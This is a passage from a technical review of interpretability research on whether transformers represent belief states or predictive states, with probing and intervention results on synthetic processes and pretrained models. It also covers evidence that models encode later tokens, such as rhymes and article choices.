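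Their remedy is to change the training. The Belief State Transformer has one encoder that reads the beginning of a text and another that reads the end of it, backwards. From the two resulting vectors, it has to predict the token after the beginning and the token before the end. Hu and colleagues prove that if it does both perfectly, the vector for the beginning determines the probabilities of all continuations. The proof reconstructs the continuation from back to front. The vector gives the probabilities of the last token, then those of the one before it given the last, and so on until the gap closes. Every step uses the same vector for the beginning, so that vector must hold everything the beginning reveals about the rest. (*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* pursues the same goal by training a transformer to predict its own next internal vector.)

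Hu and colleagues used a path-finding task to show that this matters in practice. The network is given a list of connections that form several paths out from a central point, along with a goal at the end of one path, and has to write out the route from the centre to the goal. After the first step the task is trivial, because each point leads to only one other. Ordinary transformers learn to follow the connections but not to choose the right first step, so with two paths they succeed half the time. The Belief State Transformer solved all three versions of the task, which had up to five paths or up to twenty points per path. Probes on its vector at the start could recover every later point on the route, while the ordinary transformer's vector gave incomplete information.

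The path-finding result and the ACA example are different kinds of failure. In the ACA example, a perfect predictor discards information that it can look up again, whereas the ordinary network in the path-finding task is a poor predictor that never works out the route. Neither case shows how much a well-trained transformer usually keeps at each position, and the proof shows only that it could keep less than a full state.

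### How one layer of attention builds a belief

Each belief update needs the previous belief, but a transformer processes all positions in parallel, so its first layer has no finished belief to read from the previous position. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) trained single-layer transformers on several versions of Mess3 and worked out what these networks do instead.

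They assumed that attention handles each earlier token separately and adds up the results. The best available rule is then

belief now ≈ π + the sum, over all tokens seen, of (P(state now | that token alone) − π)

where π is the belief with no history. Each token contributes a correction, calculated as if it were the only token the observer had seen. In Mess3, a correction fades as its token recedes into the past. If x is the probability of moving to each particular other state, a token n steps back keeps a fraction (1 − 3x)ⁿ of its original effect. For x = 0.15 that is 0.55 after one step, 0.30 after two and 0.17 after three.

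This rule is only an approximation. Suppose x is 0.15 and each state emits its preferred token with probability 0.6. One A raises the probability of A's state from 0.33 to 0.60. After a long run of As, the sum of corrections reaches 0.93, but the exact belief levels off at 0.82. The sum is too high because it includes the full correction for every A, even though each new A gives less new information to an observer who has just seen several others.

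The trained networks followed the approximation closely. Their attention weights depended on how far back a token was and hardly at all on which token it was, and they decayed with distance at the predicted rate. The vectors that attention copied from earlier positions pointed in three directions, one for each token, towards the corners of a triangle. After attention, the activations formed the fractal that the approximate rule predicts rather than the fractal of correct beliefs. The multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately, then stretched and compressed this shape into approximately the correct one. The match with the approximate rule was closest when the preferred token had a probability between 0.2 and 0.6.

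The theory also predicted that networks with only one attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer) would fail to learn the full geometry when x is above 1/3. In that range, 1 − 3x is negative and the process tends to leave whatever state it is in. An A one step back is then evidence against A's state, an A two steps back is evidence for it, and the direction keeps alternating with each further step. A single head can't produce this pattern because attention weights can't be negative. Networks with one head learned an incomplete geometry and predicted worse. Networks with two heads learned the full pattern, with one head supplying the positive corrections and the other the negative ones.

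This mechanism shows that a network can have belief geometry without updating its beliefs. At each position, these one-layer networks recompute an approximate belief from the tokens because they cannot revise the one they computed at the previous position. Deeper networks could, but Piotrowski and colleagues did not study them.

### Processes with no finite list of hidden states

In Mess3, the belief state and the predictive state are linear functions of each other, so probing can't show which one a network represents. Riechers and colleagues separated them by training networks on the Bloch Walk and Moon processes, which have short predictive vectors but can't be generated by any finite HMM. They stress that these vectors "do not always correspond to a probability distribution over latent variables".

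The Bloch Walk has four tokens, 0 to 3. Its predictive vector comes down to two numbers, u and v, which give a point in a disk around (0, 0). With the settings they used, the next-token probabilities are approximately

- P(0) = 0.25 + 0.069v and P(1) = 0.25 − 0.069v
- P(2) = 0.25 + 0.069u and P(3) = 0.25 − 0.069u

With no history, u and v are zero and all four tokens are equally likely. A 0 token then raises v to 0.27, which increases the probability of another 0 to about 0.269. A 0 also reverses the sign of u if u is not zero. Both u and v can be negative, and neither is a probability.

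Riechers and colleagues trained transformers and three kinds of recurrent network, including the LSTM, on sequences of eight tokens. They joined the activations of all the layers and fitted a linear map from them to the predictive vectors. For comparison, they fitted another map to the beliefs of a conventional model that remembers only the last three tokens. For the Bloch Walk, this model has 64 states and each layer of the network has 64 activations, so the network had enough dimensions to represent the model's beliefs.

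For every pair of histories, they then compared the angle between the two theoretical vectors with the angle between the vectors that the linear map recovered from the network. For the predictive vectors, the agreement was almost perfect in both transformers and LSTMs, with an R² between 0.99 and 1.00. For the conventional model, R² was 0.42 to 0.56 on the Bloch Walk and 0.36 on the Moon process. Untrained networks fitted the predictive vectors poorly.

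These networks therefore don't need a list of hidden states to develop the geometry, and the predictive description covers cases that the belief description doesn't. But the comparison rules out only one conventional model, and others might fit better. No finite HMM can produce the Bloch Walk indefinitely, but a large enough one can reproduce it exactly for eight tokens, which is all the networks saw. The argument against such a model is that it would need a great many states to represent what two numbers can.

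Like Mess3, the headline processes are a weak test of whether the networks look beyond the next token. The four equations above can be solved for u and v, so the next-token probabilities determine the whole predictive vector, and the same is true of the Moon process. Riechers and colleagues describe a better test in an appendix, using a process called FRDN. It has only two tokens, so its next-token prediction is a single number, but its predictive vector has three numbers that can vary. All the types of network they tried also learned the geometry of its predictive vectors.

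Riechers and colleagues call the Bloch Walk "quantum" and the Moon process "post-quantum", referring to the mathematics that generates the tokens. For example, u and v are two of the coordinates that physicists use to describe the state of a quantum bit. The networks ran on ordinary computers, which can easily store two coordinates. Ordinary computers can't generally replace quantum computers this way, because the number of coordinates grows exponentially with the number of quantum bits. Riechers and colleagues estimate that a network would need about 2⁴⁰⁰¹ neurons, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, to imitate a quantum computer that breaks RSA encryption.

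### Several processes at once

Real text depends on many things at once, and the size of a joint belief about them grows quickly with their number. For two unrelated processes with three hidden states each, a joint belief covers nine combinations. It takes eight numbers, since the probabilities add up to 1 and the ninth follows from the rest. But if what the observer has seen never links the two processes, a separate belief about each holds the same information in four numbers total. With five such processes, the joint belief takes 242 numbers, compared with ten for the separate beliefs.

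*Transformers learn factored representations* tested which of these a transformer learns. The training data combined three Mess3 processes and two Bloch Walks. At each step, their five outputs together determined one of 432 tokens. Nothing in a token showed which outputs it stood for, so the network could learn the five parts only from the statistics of the training data.

The transformer learned to represent the five processes separately. Linear probes recovered the predictive vector of each process. At the start of training, it took about 100 dimensions to account for 95% of the variation in the activations, and by the end it took 11. By this measure, a separate representation should require ten dimensions and a joint one 135. The five processes also occupied nearly perpendicular parts of the space, so a change in one left the others almost unaffected. A lack of space can't explain the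 separation, since networks with 480 dimensions, enough for the full joint belief, gave similar results. The separation was already visible in the token embeddings, before the first layer. Recurrent networks also separated the processes, but less consistently as they got larger.

In another experiment, a noisy channel replaced the token with a random one with some probability, and the network couldn't see when this had happened. If part of a token matches what the observer expected from the first process, the token is more likely to be genuine, which makes it better evidence about the other four processes. The beliefs about the five processes are therefore linked, and a network that keeps them separate loses some accuracy.

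The networks still represented the parts separately at first. At every noise level, the activations collapsed to around ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed there when there was little noise, but with more noise they slowly expanded into further dimensions, and the networks recovered the lost accuracy. This suggests that the networks are biased toward representing the parts separately, though enough training can overcome that bias.

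The finding complicates the conversion between probes described earlier, which relied on test probabilities being linear in the belief. That holds for the joint belief. With separate beliefs, a linear probe can still read anything that concerns one process, such as whether the first is in its second state. But it can't read the probability that the first process is in its second state and the fourth has a high u-value, because that requires multiplying quantities from different parts of the space. The probability of any complete token is a product of five such quantities.

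### Does the network use what the probe reads?

All of this evidence comes from decoding. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested whether the directions a probe finds in Shai and colleagues' Mess3 network affect the network's output. They chose a target belief, changed the final activations so that the probe's output would match that belief, and compared the network's next-token probabilities with those the belief implies.

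An ordinary regression probe, the kind that produced the original fractal, decoded the beliefs nearly perfectly, but edits based on it barely changed the output. Emneby and colleagues then tried ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. The best ridge probe had a decoding error about 40 times as large, and its picture of the fractal was visibly distorted. Yet edits based on it changed the output mostly as the beliefs predict, with about a hundredth of the error of edits based on the ordinary probe.

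The reason lies in how regression sets its weights. If we describe the activations by directions that vary independently of each other, the weight on each direction is

weight = covariance with the target / (variance of the direction + penalty)

An ordinary regression has no penalty, so a direction that barely varies gets a huge weight from even a tiny covariance with the belief. In the Mess3 network, a single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ received over 90% of the probe's squared weight, although the network does not use it. The penalty excludes such directions.

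Testing the probe on held-out data, the usual safeguard, did not reveal the problem, because the ordinary probe still decoded about ten times as accurately as the ridge probe on histories it had not seen. The sharpest details of the famous picture may therefore come from activity that has no effect, while the network uses a blurrier version. Emneby and colleagues made the successful edits at the last stage before the output, where they can affect only the next token. These edits show that the network uses the ridge probe's plane to make its current prediction, but not whether it uses a belief to form later ones.

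*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) trained five small transformers on each of three versions of a process with four hidden states and six tokens. In the easy version, most states emit one token over 70% of the time. In the hard version, no state emits any token more than 25% of the time. Once the transformers predicted almost as well as an ideal observer, X scored decoding, dynamics and interventions separately.

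To test decoding, X used a linear probe to read the beliefs from the activations. To test dynamics, X used an algorithm to sort the activations into four clusters, matched each cluster to a hidden state, and checked whether the network moved between clusters as often as the process moves between states. To test interventions, X replaced the activations at one position with the average of a chosen cluster and checked whether the output became what the corresponding state would emit. Apart from R², the numbers below are divergences from the correct probabilities, so lower is better.

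| Measure | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding, R² | 0.925 | 0.849 | 0.777 |
| Decoding error, trained network | 0.0291 | 0.0246 | 0.0029 |
| Decoding error, untrained network | 0.0319 | 0.0247 | 0.0029 |
| Dynamics error, trained network | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Dynamics error, untrained network | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| Dynamics error, shuffled clusters | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.367 |
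| Output error, no intervention | 0.785 | 0.385 | 0.0393 |
| Output error, correct cluster | 0.323 | 0.188 | 0.0223 |
| Output error, wrong cluster | 0.938 | 0.394 | 0.0228 |

Decoding succeeded everywhere, but it was no evidence of learning. Probes did about as well on untrained networks, and a probe that saw only the last four tokens did as well or better. In this process recent tokens reveal most of what there is to know, and even random weights pass them along. (Riechers and colleagues' untrained networks fitted much worse, so the value of a good decoding score depends on the process.)

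The dynamics matched in the easy and medium versions, but training made a clear difference only in the medium one. In both versions, substituting a cluster's average activations moved the output towards the right probabilities only when the cluster was the correct one. In the hard version, the choice of cluster made almost no difference. A second intervention, which swapped in activations from other sequences instead of averages, showed the same pattern. In the easy version, swapping between clusters changed the output far more than swapping within one, and this difference nearly vanished in the hard version.

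The medium version is therefore the only one in which all three tests succeeded and training improved the dynamics. The failure in the hard version is evidence against the four clusters, but not necessarily against beliefs. When tokens carry little information about the state, an ideal observer is never close to certain, and the correct beliefs form one continuous cloud that doesn't divide naturally into four. X, like Emneby and colleagues, measured the effect of interventions on the output only at the changed position.

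*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports that a probe could read the belief about a three-state HMM from OLMo-2-1B, a language model trained on ordinary text. The paper also reports that intervening failed to steer the model's predictions accordingly, even when it replaced the whole residual vector.

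## Do models trained on ordinary text track such states?

The probes on Mess3 were trained to predict the correct belief after each history, but this can't be done for ordinary text because nobody has a list of the hidden states behind it.

In *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024) give a theoretical reason to expect some kind of state anyway. The vector a perfect predictor uses to compute its next-token probabilities must hold everything in the history that bears on the next token. If an HMM generated the text, a belief about its hidden states would meet that requirement. The authors conclude that language models should represent whatever hidden structure, once known, makes the earlier words irrelevant to predicting the next one. But the requirement is weak, since a predictive state or the next-token probabilities alone would also meet it. The argument also doesn't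 establish which hidden structure to look for.

So researchers have searched for the characteristic shape without a target, used a model's own judgements as the target, put text from a source they understand into the prompt, or built a hidden variable into the training text.

### Searching for the shape

Beliefs about three hidden states lie in a triangle, as with Mess3, and beliefs about four lie in a tetrahedron. Both shapes are examples of a simplex. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google, for simplices without assuming what their corners stood for.

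The search starts with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large fixed dictionary. The SAE here covers layer 20 and has 16,384 directions, usually called features, of which about 68 are active at a typical token. Because a belief about three states needs more than one direction, Levinson then grouped features whose directions lie near a shared low-dimensional subspace, once into 512 groups and once into 768.

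For each group, Levinson ran web text through the model and kept only that group's contribution to the residual stream. Levinson then used another network to describe the resulting points as mixtures of a few extreme points, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Levinson tried two to seven extreme points and looked for the number after which adding more barely improved the fit. The search produced 13 candidates, eleven triangles and two tetrahedra, each from a group of 4 to 26 features. Random groups in the same size range produced only three.

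Weights that add up to 1 aren't necessarily probabilities. Suppose one feature is active in casual text, another in neutral text and a third in formal text. Together they may span a triangle even though the model represents only how formal the text is, not the probabilities of three possibilities. Levinson calls this tiling, and tested for it by predicting the log-probabilities of the 50 tokens whose probabilities varied most, first from the full set of weights and then from the single feature in the group that predicted them best. If the features are only tiling, the single feature should do as well as the full set.

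Five of the 13 groups passed near the corners, in the interior, or both. The table shows the share of the 50 tokens for which the weights beat the best feature.

| Group | What the corners seem to be | Near corners | Interior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512_181 | content words, function words, specialized vocabulary | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 512_229 | simple, formal and complex syntax | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| 512_471 | simple, formal third-person and instructional text | 0.00 | 0.84 |
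| 512_504 | function words, nouns, predicates | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 768_596 | third, first and second person | 0.98 | 0.16 |

None of the three random groups passed, but this is weak evidence because there were so few. If the five passes were distributed at random among the sixteen groups, there would be about a 29% chance that no random group passed. The weights also draw on every feature in the group, so they may do better just by pooling information. Levinson raises this possibility for 512_181, whose 26 features may mix several overlapping distinctions.

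Levinson also pushed activations towards a chosen corner and had another language model judge whether the continuation fitted that corner's label. The resulting scores are meaningful only if the judge can recognize the labels in unaltered text, which it couldn't do for four of the five passing groups. The exception, 768_596, had the highest steering score of any group, 0.419, but random groups scored as high as 0.358. Even in 768_596, the judge almost never recognized the second-person corner. This is the only passing group with some causal support, but it fails the test in the interior, where a model unsure between first and third person should be. The interior is also where a belief would be easiest to tell from a set of categories.

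Levinson presents these results as preliminary evidence of belief-like geometry. They support a belief state and a predictive state equally, since the successful weights are mixtures that help to predict the next token. Even a cleaner result would not have established a list of hidden states. Levinson first tried the method on a small transformer trained on three Mess3 processes and two Bloch Walks, and it recovered all five, even though no finite HMM generates a Bloch Walk.

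### Borrowing a target

Another option is to ask the model about a text and train probes to predict its answers. Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, did this with Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and a collection of short stories. After each sentence they asked the model how happy the story was on a scale from 0 to 10, and averaged the possible answers, weighted by the probability the model gave each. They did the same for five other emotions, six genres and six arbitrary concepts. Then they ran the stories again without the questions and trained linear probes to predict the ratings from the activations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error was 0.09 for emotions and genres and 0.11 for the arbitrary concepts. The information behind the ratings is therefore present while the model processes the story, even when no one asks for a rating.

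Steering the activations towards an emotion raised that emotion's rating and shifted the ratings of related emotions. For example, steering towards sadness also raised anger and lowered happiness. Adding a probe's direction at a single layer had little effect because later layers cancelled the change, so Bigelow and colleagues had to add the direction at seven layers at once.

They use the word "beliefs" loosely for these ratings. A rating of 5 could come from a model that is confident the story is moderately sad, or from one that splits its probability between 0 and 10, and averaging the answers hides the difference. The ratings also concern the story so far, not what will happen next. The study is good evidence that models form judgements about named concepts and that these judgements affect their answers, but it is little evidence for a belief state or a predictive state in the strict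 sense.

Probes can be tested more strictly when a model learns from a teacher whose beliefs are known. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) examines language models fine-tuned on the behaviour of an assistant that follows Bayes' rule. The assistant assigns probabilities to five possible values of each of several features. From layers 15 to 25 onwards, probes could read these probabilities from the fine-tuned models, both as they stood before the latest evidence and as updated after it. Beliefs over named states can therefore be decoded from the models, but the probe results don't establish whether the models use them. The size of the errors in the decoded beliefs also didn't predict how far the models' choices departed from the assistant's.

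### Supplying a known source in the prompt

Researchers can prompt a model with the output of a process they understand completely. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave the small model Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution (the bell curve), such as 533, 460, 689, 432. The model has a separate token for every number from 0 to 999, so its next-token probabilities are a full forecast of the next number. After about 100 numbers, the forecast closely matches the bell curve that generated the list.

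Sarfati and colleagues then compared the activations for lists with different means, from 300 to 700, and the same standard deviation of 100. These activations lie along a smooth curve. Activations for lists with the same mean but different standard deviations lie along another curve, roughly at right angles to the first. A linear classifier could tell nine means apart with 87% accuracy at the first layer and 99% at the last.

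The curvature matters when someone tries to change the belief. Sarfati and colleagues tried to move the forecast's mean from 300 to 500 without changing its spread. The usual method is to move halfway along the straight line between the average activations for the two ends of the range, here 300 and 700. This brought the mean to 500 but made the forecast far too wide. Moving along the curve instead, through the average activations for the means in between, kept the spread close to 100.

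The straight line fails because it leaves the curve and passes through activations that no list with a standard deviation of 100 would produce. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that single directions are often an inadequate description of what a model represents. This result is compatible with the linear belief geometry of Mess3, where the point halfway between two corners of the triangle stands for even odds between two states. Even odds between a mean of 300 and a mean of 700 is different from confidence in a mean of 500, because it gives a forecast with two peaks and a standard deviation of √(100² + 200²), or about 224. So a model that represented its belief about the mean linearly would also follow a bent path from 300 through 500 to 700, and moving in a straight line from 300 to 700 would also widen its forecast.

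To see how the belief changes, they used lists that switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700 after 1,000 numbers. The forecast's mean soon moved to 700, while its spread widened at first and took about 300 numbers to recover. An ideal observer who assumed that one unchanging bell curve produced the whole list would adapt much more slowly, still forecasting a mean of about 392 after 300 numbers from the new distribution. When the list switched back and forth many times, the model adapted faster to the later switches. An observer who allowed for sudden changes might behave like this, so even with a source this simple, which belief counts as correct depends on the hidden structure the investigator assumes.

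The result is equally good evidence for a belief state and a predictive state. Each number is independent of the others once the mean and standard deviation are known, so these two quantities fix the probability of every future sequence. Zhang and colleagues note that when the order of the data carries no information, summary statistics of the observations are enough to determine the belief about the source. Both quantities can also be read off a settled forecast of the next number, so the experiment can't show that the model represents anything beyond its next token.

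#### Hidden Markov sequences

An HMM is a harder test because the state keeps changing. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, 12 open models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters read sequences from 75 HMMs, with no further training. As the sequences got longer, the models' predictions generally approached those of an observer who knows the HMM. The models have to infer the process from the prompt, and the study compares several ways they might do it.

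Baum–Welch, the classical method, assumes a number of hidden states, estimates their transition and emission probabilities, and then tracks a belief over them. An n-gram method predicts from the last n tokens alone, with weights learned from earlier parts of the sequence. Spectral learning uses only observable statistics. It counts how often each token, each pair and each triple occurs in the prompt, and arranges the pair counts in a matrix P₂ and the triples with x in the middle in a matrix P₃(x). The matrix for token x is then

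B(x) = P₂⁺P₃(x)

where P₂⁺ is an inverse of P₂ (or the nearest thing to one). The method updates its state by multiplying it by B(x) and rescaling, just as in Jaeger's observable operator models. It needs to know how many dimensions to keep, but not what the hidden states are. It is in effect a way of learning a predictive state from counts.

No method matched the language models in every case, but the study rules out Baum–Welch, the only one that explicitly estimates a set of hidden states. Baum–Welch predicted well even from short sequences, while the language models improved gradually.

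The study then probes one model, Qwen-3-1.7B, using only the directions along which its activations vary most. This avoids the nearly constant directions that misled the ordinary probe in Emneby and colleagues' experiment. With 243 of these directions, a probe recovered the correct belief about a three-state HMM almost perfectly from the second layer onwards, and reproduced a noisy version of the fractal.

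To find out what the model uses, the researchers replaced activations with ones from a different history. In later layers, this changed the prediction to match that history. But when hidden states changed slowly and tokens were noisy, replacing the whole residual vector in the first three layers did not have this effect, even though the belief could already be decoded there. Later layers can still gather evidence from earlier positions, which the replacement leaves unchanged.

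In the same slow and noisy setting, predictions based on the latest token alone were easy to decode, but altering them had almost no effect. Altering the n-gram quantity had the largest effect, ahead of the spectral state. The study concludes that the models rely on finite-window approximations, even where a longer memory would predict better. Such an approximation would be the summary of recent history that Littman and colleagues contrasted with both belief states and full predictive states. However, the comparison favours the n-gram method, because its "belief" is its score for each possible next token, and the researchers judged every intervention by its effect on the next token.

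A better test is whether a model keeps information that matters for later tokens but doesn't change the next-token probabilities. In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report that open language models given HMM sequences do keep such parts of the belief. These parts remained decodable even after post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant or agent. The paper also cites a finding by Balcells and colleagues that open models use this kind of belief geometry to make predictions. These results are evidence for a state that holds information about tokens beyond the next one, but they don't favour beliefs over predictions.

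However, post-training can reduce the effect of such information on behaviour even when the information remains decodable. Li and colleagues took small transformers trained on artificial processes and fine-tuned them on example answers that ignored part of the belief. Within the ignored part, the component that affects the next token stayed 98% as decodable as before, but the ignored part's influence on the network's decisions fell to 15% of its earlier value.

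### Planting a hidden variable in natural-looking text

The remaining approach is to build training text around a known variable rather than study existing models. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) had a language model, Gemma-2-2B, write 400,000 short documents while a hidden process altered its activations. Jerpelea chose eight unrelated SAE features, assigned them positions in a ring, and added exactly one of them to the model's activations at every token. With probability 0.95 the same feature stayed on for the next token, and otherwise one of its two neighbours in the ring replaced it. The resulting text reads more or less like web text, but its wording varies slightly with the active feature.

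This provides the missing target. Jerpelea could run the writing model under each of the eight features and see what probability it gave to the token that actually appeared. An ideal observer's belief then follows from the usual kind of update:

b′(j) ∝ P(x | text so far, feature j) × Σᵢ b(i)T(i, j)

where T(i, j) is the probability of moving from feature i to feature j. Each token carries little evidence, so even this observer identifies the active feature only 76.2% of the time.

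Jerpelea trained a 110-million-parameter transformer from scratch on the documents, about 102 million tokens, and fitted linear probes to predict the ideal observer's beliefs from the transformer's activations. The probe on the best layer reached an R² of 0.49 and identified the active feature 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. The transformer had to learn the eight features from the text alone, while the ideal observer had access to the model that wrote it.

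Most of that fit comes from identifying the current feature, not from having learned how features follow one another. A control transformer trained on text in which the active feature could jump to any of the other seven still reached an R² of 0.41 on the ring documents. The remaining 0.08 is probably what the first transformer gained from having learned the ring. The two transformers performed the same on the part of each document before the first switch, where having learned the ring doesn't help.

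Of these studies, this one gives the most direct support for a belief over named states. With an ordinary HMM, a fixed matrix converts beliefs into test probabilities, so probing can't distinguish the two. Here the conversion depends on the text, because the same feature can make a word more likely in one document and less likely in another. The eight probabilities are therefore hard to explain as a by-product of a few test probabilities. But the states have names only because Jerpelea planted them, and the result doesn't show which variables a model tracks in unaltered text.

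Jerpelea also examined how the transformer arranges the eight states themselves, as opposed to its beliefs about them. The average activations for the eight states formed a ring in the right order, but lingering traces of the previous state, which is always a neighbour, could have produced this ring. Jerpelea therefore repeated the analysis using only the tokens before each document's first switch. The ring disappeared from the two main directions of variation, but a search found another plane in which the averages traced a circle, accounting for 38% of the variation among them. Of the 2,520 possible orders of eight states around a circle, the true one fitted best. In the control transformers, the true order did not fit unusually well.

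This may explain some of the shapes that researchers find among learned features, such as the circle formed by the days of the week. A model may place concepts near each other because one tends to follow the other in text. Both descriptions predict the ring, because neighbouring states lead to similar futures, and an observer who can't rule out a recent switch will always give some extra probability to the neighbours. Jerpelea did not intervene on the activations, so it is unknown whether the transformer uses either the ring or the beliefs when it predicts.

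## How much of its own coming text does a model already encode?

When a model reads text that a person wrote, its expectation about the next sentence is a forecast of that person's behaviour. When the model itself is writing, the next sentence is its own future behaviour, so forecasting the sentence and intending to write it are hard to tell apart. A probe that finds "rabbit" in the activations several words before the model writes it measures both at once. (For an agent they separate again when a tool replies, because the model writes the command and the environment writes the result.)

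Researchers can get the correct answer for a model's own coming text by running the model and recording what it writes, which they can't do for the hidden states behind ordinary text. The recorded continuation is called a rollout, and text the model generated is called on-policy.

A prompt can determine a later word before the model encodes it. If a model always picks its most likely token, the prompt determines everything it will write, yet the model may not do the computation behind the hundredth word until it gets there. A probe's success in predicting later tokens also doesn't prove that the model planned them. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that only ever outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its later tokens, but the task needs no planning.

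### Reading later tokens from one position

Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) introduced the basic method in *Future Lens*, using GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They took the vector at one position in one layer and trained a map from it to the tokens the model would output later. For example, the model continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City", and the method tests whether "York" as well as "New" can already be predicted from the vector at "in".

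The simplest maps were linear. The researchers got better results by transplanting the vector into a second run of the model, on an unrelated prompt they had optimized to bring out the information in the vector. At best, this method recovered the model's later tokens just over 48% of the time, compared with 20% for a bigram baseline, which guesses each token from the one before it.

The 48% is somewhat too high as a measure of what the vector alone encodes. The second run also received the tokens in between, so it already had "New" when it had to produce "York". Pal and colleagues also tested only positions where the model had predicted the next token of the text correctly, which are easier than average. Accuracy rose from 26% when the model's confidence in that next token was below 30% to 95% when it was above 90%.

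More recently, Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, had three open models continue passages of general text and trained linear probes to predict the token a given number of steps ahead. A probe succeeded if the right token was among its top five predictions. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens it was no better than predicting the most frequent tokens. The models always took their most likely token, so random sampling can't explain the failure. Either the models did not yet encode the eighth token or they encoded it in a form that a linear probe couldn't read. The result also concerns only exact tokens, and a model could encode the topic of its next paragraph without encoding any of the words.

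In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how much foresight models have when they reason step by step towards an answer. They used 12 kinds of task and two models, Qwen3-32B and a smaller model they had trained on those tasks. They trained small nonlinear probes to predict, from each position in the written reasoning, the next eight tokens, the total length of the reasoning and the final answer.

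In the Parity task, the model must say whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a list. The probe's accuracy on the final answer was 51%, which is chance, just after the smaller model had worked through the second-to-last digit, and 97% after the last digit. The prompt contains the whole list, so the correct answer was fixed from the start, but judging by the probe, the model did not have it until it finished counting.

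On easier questions, such as those that test common sense, the probe could often guess the answer from the first few reasoning tokens. Xu and colleagues regard this as a rough impression rather than a plan, because the early guesses were less accurate than the answers the model gave when it skipped the reasoning altogether. (Some of that gap could be the probe's fault.)

The probe could predict the reasoning itself only a short way ahead. In the smaller model, its top five guesses included the right token more than half the time for the next two tokens. The guesses stayed accurate further ahead only in tasks like Parity, where the reasoning follows a regular pattern. As the counting example shows, this kind of foresight calls for caution. The probe could also predict the length of the reasoning in Parity, but that length depends on the length of the list, which is in the model's input. It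 predicted length poorly in a task where the length depended on the route between two points in a network.

### Rhymes and articles

Encoding words further ahead is more useful in rhyming verse than in general text. Ma and Rui gave models the first line of a couplet and trained probes to predict the word that would end the second line, on average eight tokens after the line break. Probes at the line break predicted this word far better than the probes for general text predicted words at that distance. In the larger models, they also did clearly better than probes at the first word of the second line.

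However, the first line already determines that the second must rhyme with *fright*. A probe that can read this constraint will often predict "night", whether or not the model has encoded a particular rhyming word. To test whether the models used the information at the line break, Ma and Rui replaced the vectors there, in every layer, with those from a prompt whose first line had a different rhyme. For comparison, they did the same at the last word of the first line. The table shows how often the second line then used the new rhyme.

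| Model | Last word replaced | Line break replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Of the 14 models tested, only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. Around layer 30, five attention heads copy the rhyme from the line's last word to the line break, and later computation uses that copy. The other models attend to the word itself whenever they use the rhyme, as Hu and colleagues' predictor of ACA and BCB does. So a rhyme can be decodable at the line break even when the model gets it from somewhere else.

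Even in Gemma-3-27B, the result shows that the model has stored a rhyme, but not necessarily that it has chosen a word. Hanna and Ameisen set a stricter standard for planning. The model must represent a later word, and that representation must cause it both to write the word (forward planning) and to write a context that leads up to the word (backward planning).

The best-known evidence that a model encodes words it has yet to write comes from Anthropic's 2025 study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, summarized in *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026). Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model had features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before it wrote the next line. In a test on 25 poems, injecting the feature for another word at the line break made the next line end with that word 70% of the time. The rest of the line also changed. With the "rabbit"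 feature active, the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", and with that feature suppressed, it wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The Anthropic researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems.

Results from open models are mixed. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) steered 23 open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, by adding a vector at a single token near the end of the first line. This changed the rhyme in nearly all of them. It also changed the words before the rhyme, so that Gemma-2-9B's "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". When the researchers removed the first line and the final rhyming word, the model filled in a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance. This is good evidence that the model words the line to fit the coming rhyme, but weaker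 evidence of a plan, because the steering usually worked best at the last word of the first line, where it may simply change which sound the model represents as the one to rhyme with.

Jacopin looked for a plan for the rhyme at the line break in four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and didn't find one. Replacing the whole vector at the line break in every layer changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced. Injecting the feature for a word made that word the first of the new line in 703 of 720 samples but did not change the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen likewise found that Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters often identify the rhyme in advance but seldom plan far ahead for it.

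The causal evidence is better over shorter distances. A model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen found features for the coming noun already active at that point. Turning them off made Qwen-3 models less likely to write "an", and amplifying them corrected many cases where a model had wrongly chosen "a". The effect was much weaker when the researchers froze all the other features, so the noun's features act partly through other features and not only by directly raising the probability of "an". Performance again depended on model size, with the 14-billion-parameter model getting over 80% of the "an" cases right and the two smallest always choosing "a".

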